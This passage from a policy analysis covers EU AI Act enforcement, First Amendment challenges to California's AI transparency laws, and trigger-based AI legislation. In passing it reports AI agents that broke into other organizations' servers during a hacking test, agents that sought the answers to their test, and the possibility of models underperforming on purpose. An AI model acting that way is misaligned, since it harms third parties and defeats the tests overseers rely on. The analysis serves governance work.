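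The Code of Practice lets companies update their frameworks, so a company that expected a model to fail could raise its risk tier a month before release. It would have to record how and why it made the change and send the new version to the AI Office, which makes the change harder to get away with but doesn't rule it out.

The main restraint is that officials can reject the company's reasons. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General cannot penalize a framework just because its thresholds are too high. The Commission can argue that a company with such thresholds has failed to reduce systemic risk as Article 55 requires, and then order it to do more. In this respect the Code resembles SB 1047 more than SB 53, since SB 1047 also let companies write their own protocols but held them to an outside standard.

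The "state-of-the-art" standard is vague, like reasonable care. It becomes more demanding as testing methods improve, so legislators don't have to rewrite the rule every year. But if the best available test for a danger is poor, a company can satisfy the Code by using it, though it would still have to allow for the uncertainty in the results when setting its safety margin.

SB 53 is stricter in one way, because a company violates the law just by breaking its own framework. In the EU, the Commission would have to show that the same conduct also breached the AI Act.

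### Too burdensome or too weak?

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Code does go further than the Act in some respects. It includes independent outside evaluators and forecasts of when a company's models will become more dangerous, and Article 55 of the Act mentions neither.

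Signing the Code is voluntary, but in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that testing the most capable models with outside experts is an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the Commission applies that view to Meta, it will be treating part of the Code as binding on a company that refused to sign it.

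Some of the industry's opposition to the Code has little to do with its safety rules. Google signed the Code but warned that it and the Act could slow the development of AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. xAI signed only part of the Code, saying that it supported the aims of the safety chapter but objected to the copyright rules.

Latham & Watkins raise the more practical concern that the Code's guidelines for compliance and audits may conflict with the way companies already work. For example, the Code's preferred arrangement puts an executive who doesn't run research or products in charge of monitoring risk. A company whose head of research is also in charge of monitoring risk would have to reorganize or justify its own arrangement. METR (2025) has made the paperwork easier by publishing a template framework, based mainly on the Code, with sample wording and blanks to fill in. A company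 still has to do the tests, and a template also makes it easier to produce a framework that looks better than it is.

The people who led the drafting worried that the computing threshold would cover too many models. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, including many well behind the frontier. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or let companies show quickly that a model didn't belong in the category. This is a good objection to how widely the duties apply, but not to imposing them on OpenAI or Google.

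Civil-society groups complained that companies had diluted the Code. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that model developers had attended dedicated workshops with the people leading the drafting, while other participants had fewer chances to influence the text. When the final version came out, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, called it weakened and objected that the AI Office would get important information only once a model was on the market.

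Companies' privileged access doesn't prove that they obtained any particular change, and the drafters also took comments from civil society. But The Future Society's objection applies to the final text, which lets companies submit the full report after release. A company that can't find a qualified evaluator may also go ahead without one, even though the lack of outside testing is a reason for more caution. The drafters acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" but considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. The objection and the drafters' assessment could both be right, because few other frameworks are as demanding.

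### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

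The AI agent hacks became public just before these powers took effect. Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about them beforehand, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission may have known without telling Parliament.

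The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents model providers in Europe. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that this was the first time the Commission had used its new powers.

Some of the requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company can be fined for giving a misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

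In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. "Investigating" may be too strong, because in November Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step.

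The Act's research exemption is also a legal obstacle for the Commission. Constantin reports that some lawyers think it puts the companies' tests beyond the Commission's reach. It covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that OpenAI's test became real-world testing when the agents reached another company's servers. OpenAI could reply that it never intended to test its models there. As with the reporting duty, the Commission would have a harder case if only unreleased models had been involved.

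The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release. But that won't help the Commission much if the exemption applies, because the Commission can't fine a company just for breaking the Code.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said that all the companies had answered the first requests and her staff were analyzing the replies. She added that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes didn't seem to know what their own agents were doing.

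By early December the Commission had announced no finding against any company under the rules for systemic risk, and no fine.

Three advocacy groups, including The Future Society, have asked EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and orders to take models off the market. In their letter, which Uuk (2026) summarizes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the groups point out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own reports. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those reports, including test results and computing power use. In 2025, the people who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and thought it would need to pay much more to compete for technical experts.

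The Commission also has to consider how Washington would react. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation, Soares reports. A large fine against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably provoke a similar response. Enforcement is now four months old, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

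## First Amendment limits on forced safety disclosures

An American state that copied the EU's reporting duties would face a constitutional objection that matters much less in Europe. The First Amendment restricts both censorship and compelled speech, meaning speech that the government forces a person or company to make. California's SB 53 forces AI companies to publish documents about their models, so the companies could challenge it on this ground. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, has already blocked other California laws that made companies write about risk.

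### The three tests

The result of a compelled-speech case often depends on how strictly the court examines the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three levels of scrutiny in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that tell a speaker what to talk about. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses if a less restrictive measure would have worked.

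Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, which is mainly advertising and other speech closely tied to buying and selling. The test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. Misleading commercial speech gets no protection. To regulate other commercial speech, the state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary.

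The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let the state require him to add that they might owe court costs. Under this test, a state can compel a commercial disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" if it is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass this test.

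Suppose a state made every developer publish its model's score on a standard test of knowledge about pathogens. Under *Zauderer*, the state would mostly have to show that the score was factual and related to safety. Under *Central Hudson*, it would need to show that publishing scores improved safety. Under strict scrutiny, the developer could win by showing that the state could have run the test itself.

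The Supreme Court limited *Zauderer* in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was true, but it described the state's services instead of the centers' own, and the Court called abortion "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Court added that it wasn't questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible.

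That reassurance helps defenders of safety laws less than it seems to, because lower courts disagree about what makes a warning controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule that made shops warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket. Courts have since rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger, as they also do about catastrophic risk from AI.

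### The rulings closest to AI frameworks

The table lists the cases most relevant to SB 53. All the results come from early rulings, in which the courts decided only who was likely to win.

| Case and law | What companies had to state | Test | Result | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), social media reports | How they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation | Strict | Likely unconstitutional | California agreed in 2025 not to enforce these parts |
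| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), children's online safety | How their services might expose children to harmful content, and how they would reduce the risk | Strict | Likely unconstitutional | A judge blocked the whole act in March 2025, and the state appealed |
| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026), SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2 | Greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Intermediate | Likely constitutional | In force; first reports fell due on 10 November |
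| Same case, SB 253, Scope 3 | Emissions from suppliers, customers and other third parties | Strict | Likely unconstitutional | Back in the trial court |
| Same case, SB 261 | Financial risks from climate change | Strict | Likely unconstitutional | Blocked |
| *xAI v. Bonta*, AB 2013 | A summary of the data used to train their AI models | Intermediate, in the trial court | Judge refused to block the law | In force; appeal argued on 18 November |

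In *X Corp.*, the trial court applied *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit held that the reports weren't commercial speech because they made companies take positions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The judges suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing content-moderation policies, but California had gone further by choosing the topics and asking companies to explain themselves on each.

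*NetChoice* is more worrying for an AI safety law because it involved reports about risk. The Ninth Circuit objected that companies had to "opine on and mitigate the risk" of children seeing harmful content. It held that the First Amendment applied even though the reports were confidential and went to the state only on request. Part of the court's concern was that companies would end up censoring other people's speech, which is much less of a concern with a report on whether a model could help make a nerve agent.

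The climate ruling of 9 November 2026 is the most useful guide because the court applied different tests to different kinds of corporate reporting. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 253 and the later SB 53, as The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes. The majority compared Scope 1 and 2 reports, which give facts about a company's own operations, to product warnings for investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) adds that the court credited studies finding that such reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

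Scope 3 reports concern other companies' emissions, often estimated from industry averages, and the court thought their link to investment decisions was too weak. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), SB 261 failed because it required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court considered these predictions and judgments value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject, which the state was forcing companies to express within its own framework.

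The ruling could still change. Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked all of SB 253, because he thought emissions figures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. If a larger panel or the Supreme Court agreed with him, many of SB 53's disclosures would probably face strict scrutiny. WilmerHale warns that the trial judge could also strike down SB 253's surviving parts by finding them inseparable from Scope 3. That seems unlikely, because the law expressly allows courts to remove an invalid provision and keep the rest, as National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) points out.

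### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013, three days before it took effect. The law requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data, including where it came from, roughly how much there was and whether it included copyrighted material or personal information. National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026) reports that xAI also accused the state of destroying its trade secrets without compensation. That claim threatens SB 53 less, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

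Judge Jesus Bernal ruled in March that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. xAI argued that the law was meant to root out bias, which would have made it an attempt to favor certain viewpoints. Bernal rejected this because the remarks about bias came from a supporter's testimony, not from the text of the law. He thought the summaries might well be factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* anyway because the case differed so much from *Zauderer*, which involved a misleading advertisement. He then found it too early to decide whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood (MLex, 2026).

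Supporters of AB 2013 want the appeals court to apply the lighter test. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026), Whitmer and Rashkovich compare the summaries to an ingredient label. The Knight First Amendment Institute also sides with California, arguing in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. The institute exists to defend free speech, so its support is more telling than a safety group's.

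The appeal seems to be going well for California. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on climate and drug prices. The drug-price decision, the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), concerned an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report pricing information to a state agency. The court held that the reports were commercial speech but did not decide whether *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer* applied.

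Even so, California can't rely on the Oregon precedent yet. Drug manufacturers have asked the Supreme Court to overturn it, and in June the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case, as Moreno reported in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (2026). In a brief supporting the manufacturers, xAI (2026) accused the Ninth Circuit of having "radically expanded" the category of commercial speech.

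A narrow ruling for xAI might affect only training data disclosures. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad one could also undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It adds that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies more grounds to sue and could delay new laws.

### SB 53, part by part

A state can fairly easily defend requiring a company to publish a safety framework it already has. This resembles the disclosure of existing policies that the *X Corp.* judges thought a state could require, and the framework describes the company's own operations, as Scope 1 reports do. But SB 53 makes a company address ten topics the state chose, even if it had no policy on them. These topics are less politically charged than hate speech, though a company that thinks AI catastrophe is unrealistic might object to explaining how it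 prevents one.

California would first have to persuade a court that a safety framework is commercial speech. AB 2013's summaries help customers choose a model. A framework for preventing bioterrorism is less useful to them, because a terrorist using the model endangers customers no more than anyone else. The state could answer that investors want to know whether a company might cause a disaster. That argument would bring the case closer to the emissions ruling, although SB 53 is mainly about public safety.

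The duty to follow the framework governs conduct, so it isn't compelled speech in itself. But if a court struck down the duty to have one, a company could withdraw its framework and leave the state with nothing to enforce.

SB 53's requirement that large developers summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model is the part of the law most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Some of what they publish will be fact, such as a test score. But a statement that the remaining risk of a mass-casualty attack is acceptably low combines a forecast with a judgment about how much risk the public should bear. The subject is also contested, and the state defines what counts as a catastrophe. Much the same features made SB 261 likely to fail.

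California could argue that SB 53 doesn't dictate what developers conclude about risk. A developer can write that its model poses no serious risk, whereas the glyphosate rule made companies repeat a warning they disputed. This difference may not be enough for SB 53 to survive a First Amendment challenge, since SB 261 also let companies reach their own conclusions.

If a court applied strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain why less restrictive measures wouldn't work. In the climate case, the judges mentioned one such measure, incentives for voluntary disclosure. California may find that alternative hard to dismiss because twelve companies had published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, most or all of them voluntarily. The state could reply that voluntary disclosure was unreliable, citing xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card. It would find it harder to prove that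 disclosure reduces catastrophic risk. It had emissions studies to support SB 253, but nobody has comparable data for AI.

**Confidential reports to the state.** Reports of critical safety incidents are easier to defend than risk assessments because they mostly describe what happened. One category, deception by a model, requires more judgment because the developer has to decide whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

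The regular summaries of risk from internal use are harder to defend. *NetChoice* suggests that confidentiality won't exempt them from the First Amendment, and a model that no customer can buy has little to do with a commercial transaction, whereas the Oregon drug reports concerned products already on sale. Confidentiality might still help the state under strict scrutiny, because telling one state office about a danger is a smaller burden than announcing it publicly. It also helps that SB 53 only requires a company to summarize assessments it has made.

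SB 53's ban on false statements is the provision most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, at least for system cards and marketing, because *Central Hudson* gives no protection to misleading commercial speech. The ban is less secure when applied to an executive's essay or testimony about the future of AI. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about winning the Medal of Honor, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can protect even deliberate lies. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces the problem, because it protects a company that sincerely misjudges a risk.

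Legislators could make the vulnerable provisions less open to First Amendment challenges by requiring facts instead of opinions, as Sokhansanj and Arnold recommend. SB 53's documents contain many judgments partly because companies decide what goes into them. Requiring every developer to report the same measurements would be more prescriptive but probably easier to defend in court.

### Would a rule on conduct avoid the problem?

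SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it secures an unreleased model's weights. A law that instead required two employees to approve any copying of those weights would be more intrusive, but it wouldn't make the company state anything. Courts usually uphold economic rules of this kind if the legislature had a rational basis for them, which is a much easier test for a law to pass than intermediate scrutiny.

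In the climate ruling, the court thought SB 261 was too broad partly because California could have regulated emissions directly. If a court applied the same reasoning to SB 53's risk reports, a developer could argue that the state should have required better security or monitoring instead. A legislature that chose disclosure because it seemed less burdensome could therefore lose in court because of that choice.

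This is an argument for some mandates, but not for abandoning disclosure. Rules on conduct are hard to enforce without records, so most mandates also compel some speech. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish protocols, and Illinois requires them to publish redacted audit reports. Records that help officials enforce a safety rule are probably easier to defend than standalone statements about risk, because governments have long required accident logs and inspection records. But the reporting requirement in *NetChoice* failed even though it was tied to a duty to reduce risk, so such a link doesn't guarantee that a requirement will survive.

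California's November lawsuit against OpenAI avoids most of these difficulties because the monitoring and isolation the state seeks would not require OpenAI to publish an opinion about catastrophic risk.

### Are models and code protected speech?

A company might argue that software is speech, so a rule about how it builds a model is also a rule about speech. Courts have accepted part of this argument. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing encryption source code. The court later withdrew that opinion and never issued a replacement. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

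But the government can still regulate code that counts as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. A requirement to protect model weights from theft fits this reasoning well, since it doesn't stop the company from expressing anything. Weights also have a weaker claim to being speech than source code does, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions.

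The First Amendment argument is stronger when a rule changes a model's answers. xAI challenged a Colorado law on this ground. The law would require developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in areas such as hiring and health care. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI argued that it would have to retrain or constrain its chatbot, Grok, to fit the state's views on fairness.

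A rule requiring filters on questions about pathogens would also restrict speech based on its content. But the state would have a better case than Colorado's, because preventing mass murder is clearly a compelling interest and the filter need not favor any political opinion. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are anyone's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to hold that they were.

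Licensing would be the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge if courts treat models as speech. A law that forbids a company to publish weights without permission would look like a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which courts distrust even more than compelled disclosure. The government could reply that it was controlling a dangerous tool, as in *Corley*. It would have a stronger case for licensing models that stay on the company's servers, because the company could still publish its research.

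Mandates on security, monitoring and testing environments are therefore easier to defend under the First Amendment than transparency requirements, because they affect expression very little. This isn't true of mandates in general. A licence for open-weight models could be harder to defend than SB 53.

### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 adopted the compelled-speech argument as federal policy. It directed the commerce secretary to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It also directed the Attorney General to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. States with laws the administration considered burdensome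 could lose some federal broadband money.

None of this cancelled SB 53. Zhang and colleagues write that the federal government generally can't override these state laws without an act of Congress. A federal agency can override state law only within the powers Congress gave it, and it's doubtful that a commission created to regulate communications can decide what AI developers publish about bioweapons. The task force can ask a court to strike down a law, but the court would apply the same tests as in a company's lawsuit.

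The Justice Department's intervention in xAI's Colorado case has limited relevance to frontier safety laws. The department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by encouraging discrimination based on race and sex. SB 53 doesn't address discrimination, so the federal government would need a different argument against it.

If Congress replaced the state laws with a national duty to publish risk assessments, that duty would face the same First Amendment objection as California's, because the amendment restricts Congress too. A federal law would avoid a separate objection to state rules on conduct, which is that they unconstitutionally regulate business in other states. xAI made this argument against Colorado, and a developer could make it against a California security rule for a data center in Texas. This argument has been less promising since 2023,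 when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers elsewhere.

No lawsuit against SB 53 itself had surfaced by early December 2026, 11 months after it took effect. The largest developers already published frameworks, and a company that sued to keep its safety plans secret would attract unwelcome attention. The risk of a challenge will rise if California seeks its first penalty under the act, because the developer could then raise the First Amendment as a defense. Challenges to New York's and Illinois's laws could come later, since New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's main duties begin a year after that.

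## Laws that tighten when a trigger is met

A legislature can combine disclosure requirements and a mandate in one law, with the mandate binding nobody until a stated condition, the trigger, is met. *California SB 53* (2025) has size thresholds but no trigger for stricter duties. In its findings, the California Legislature predicted that models from smaller companies might one day pose a catastrophic risk, but wrote only that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

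A trigger clause has five parts. In a law about AI hacking they might look like this:

1. The indicator is what officials measure, such as how many of 100 hacking tasks a model completes without help.
2. The threshold is the level that counts, such as 60 tasks.
3. The decider is whoever rules that a model has reached the threshold, such as a state laboratory.
4. The duty is what the developer must then do, such as monitor all its AI agents in real time.
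5. The end is the condition that lifts the duty, such as defenses improving until the same model completes fewer than 30 tasks.

Drafters tend to neglect the fifth part. The federal AI Kill Switch Act, for example, sets no expiry date for a shutdown order.

This design appeals because people can support the same bill even if they disagree about how fast AI will advance. A legislator who thinks models will probably never complete 60 of the tasks expects the duty never to take effect, while one who expects them to do so next year knows the duty will apply when it is needed. They still have to agree on what level would be dangerous, but that is easier to agree on than when AI will reach it.

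American banking law has worked this way since 1991. A bank whose capital falls below a set ratio must submit a recovery plan and limit its growth. If its tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators normally have to take it over or close it within 90 days. Congress wanted to stop regulators from giving failing banks more time, as they had in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s.

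### If-then commitments

For AI, the idea grew out of the if-then commitments in companies' safety frameworks, under which a developer delays a dangerous model until the matching safeguards are ready. Holden Karnofsky argued for these commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. He thought companies could make them voluntarily and regulators might later enforce them. A few months earlier, in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had asked governments for rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows.

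Karnofsky later led the rewrite in which Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A company can delete a voluntary commitment when its trigger is about to be met, and a statute would remove that option. A statute wouldn't solve the other problem Anthropic described, that the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold.

### Four triggers and the events of 2026

Events in 2026 provide a rough test of four kinds of trigger. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity. In July, its models attacked Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" cyber level. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, that level roughly means a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

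| Trigger | When it would have fired | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | February, if the law applied whenever tests could not rule the capability out; later, if it required proof | Test the model half-heartedly |
| Incident | Never under SB 53's definition; by 21 July under a broader one | Don't look for incidents, or call them minor |
| Developer's declaration | 1 September, or 7 August if "cannot rule out" counted | Say nothing |
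| Date or official review | 2027 at the earliest | Lobby to postpone or delete it |

When a capability trigger is met depends heavily on how the law treats uncertainty. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High only as a precaution, so a law that required proof of the capability would not have applied to it. A law that applied unless the developer could rule out the capability would have imposed its duties five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

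If the law had required proof, getting it would have been dangerous, because the July attack began in a hacking test meant to measure the indicator. Duties to isolate and monitor such tests therefore have to apply from the start, even if the law postpones other duties.

A developer could also keep a score down by giving the model poor tools, allowing it too few attempts or testing an early version. The model might distort the score too. The July agents were looking for the answers to their test, which would have made them seem more capable than they were. A model that failed on purpose would seem less capable than it was. Tests run by outsiders would mostly help with distortion by the developer.

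Computing power is harder to fake, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is a poor measure of danger. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below SB 53's computing threshold, although American government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A law could also let an official body choose the indicator. A proposed ballot measure filed with the California Attorney General would have a commission define a "Frontier Capability Threshold" using objective, measurable criteria. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposal of this kind in which companies would notify a commission before expanding an AI system's capabilities, and the commission could delay the expansion in limited circumstances. The body could keep the indicator up to date,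 but companies would know much less when the law passed about what they were agreeing to.

An incident trigger avoids most arguments about tests because it responds to a real event, but deciding which incidents count is difficult. California's Office of Emergency Services considered the July hack too minor for SB 53, so a trigger that used the law's definition would not have fired. A trigger that covered any break-in by a model at another organization could have fired in May, when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, but only if someone had noticed and told the state. Otherwise, it would have fired by 21 July, when OpenAI acknowledged that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

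If reporting an incident brings expensive new duties, companies have a reason not to look very hard for incidents. Penalties can strengthen that incentive. According to the Bureau of AI's unsigned blog post *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an updated version of the federal FRONTIER Act would add civil penalties for near misses. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within 10 days to a system run by NASA. An AI law could likewise waive the fine for a promptly reported incident while still imposing the new safety duty. It could also count reports from victims and employees toward the trigger, so that a company would gain little by staying silent.

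The worst feature of an incident trigger is that it tightens the law only after an incident. It works well if small accidents come before large ones, as they did in 2026, but it is useless if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

A trigger that depends on the developer's own declaration draws on what the developer knows, and OpenAI's conduct is some evidence that companies will admit to crossing a threshold. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and 25 days later it declared that the model had reached it. Two days after that, it began releasing the model to selected customers, reserving the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The declaration came too late to help with the July attack, which Hugging Face had announced 47 days before it.

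OpenAI might have been less forthcoming if its declaration had brought a two-month government review. OpenAI itself wrote the consequences of reaching the Critical level, and it can rewrite both those consequences and the level's definition. SB 53's ban on false statements would make it risky for a company to deny a result it knew about, but would not stop it from delaying the test or honestly persuading itself that the result was unclear. A declaration is therefore useful as an extra trigger, but a law should not rely on it alone.

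A law can use a date as its trigger, which requires no measurement. Illinois's audits begin in 2028 regardless of how capable the models are by then. SB 53's yearly review of its thresholds, which starts in 2027 according to the Carnegie Endowment, is much weaker because it creates no duties automatically and only gives legislators an occasion to act.

Companies that dislike a date can fight it in the legislature. The California State Assembly lists the removal of SB 53's 2030 audit clause among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislatures can also move a date after enacting it, as Colorado did in 2025 when it postponed its law on AI discrimination by about five months.

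A law could combine several triggers and impose the duty when the first one fires. In 2026 a "cannot rule out" trigger would have done the most good because it was the only one that would clearly have fired before July. It would also have produced the most false alarms, which are tolerable if the law requires live monitoring but much less so if it requires a halt to training.

### Saturated tests and late thresholds

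A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show how much they differ. Suppose the hacking law requires much stronger safeguards at a second threshold of 95 tasks. One model completes 97 tasks and its successor completes 99. The successor might be only slightly better, or it might be able to attack a power grid, and the test can't show which. Anthropic had already encountered a version of this problem with its quick biology tests.

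A legislature could name a capability in the statute, such as breaking into a well-defended hospital network, and let an agency replace the test for it once models score near its maximum. The law would last longer, but the agency would have more discretion. The statute could also treat such a score as crossing the threshold until the developer produces better evidence. That would give developers a reason to pay for harder tests, though it could burden a safe model if nobody knew how to build a harder test.

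The threshold also has to leave time to build the safeguards. If a capability doubles every four months and a safeguard takes eight months to build, the capability will double twice before the safeguard is ready, so the threshold has to be a quarter of the dangerous level. If the safeguard takes a year, the threshold has to be an eighth. In general, the threshold should be the dangerous level divided by 2^(preparation time / doubling time).

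The inputs to this formula are guesses, and the right threshold depends heavily on the doubling time. If the capability doubles every two months instead of four, a safeguard that takes eight months to put in place needs a threshold at one-sixteenth of the dangerous level, and a law that set it at one-quarter would trigger four months too late. Legislators can reduce the delay by requiring companies to prepare the slowest safeguards in advance, so that they only need to be switched on when the trigger is met.

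Banking is a discouraging precedent for these laws. The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that capital triggers had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis, partly because a bank's capital often falls only after its other problems are well advanced. The office recommended adding earlier warning signs. AI incidents are also a late indicator, since they often reveal a weakness that had existed for months.

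### Executive Order N-9-26

California's law had no trigger, so the governor had to initiate any response himself. "After that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this," Newsom told Politico, according to the California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026). He was considering a special legislative session, executive action and the use of state agencies' existing powers.

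The Governor of California began with an executive order, *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September. In it he cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, hacking by AI agents that had in some cases gone undetected for months, and calls from within the industry for stricter regulation. The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, and it sped up the two auditing laws he had just signed, SB 813 and AB 1405.

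The agency had to address the feasibility and likely effectiveness of at least four changes:

- placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' labs to carry out periodic audits;
- having outsiders verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of losses of control, such as the recent ones.

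None of these duties would depend on a trigger. The order put no new duty on AI developers, because a governor acting alone can tell state agencies what to study but can't rewrite SB 53. For the second change, Newsom suggested having an independent verification organization decide which standards were good enough. That would have shifted control of the standard from the developer to a private verifier and made the state's role less direct.

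### AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond

The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and the experts Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Jason Goldman and Gillian Hadfield. The report goes further than the order on who writes the standard. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters reports that the standards would draw on national and international ones.

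Most of the recommendations would apply as soon as a law took effect. Two are triggered powers.

| Recommendation | When it would apply |
|---|---|
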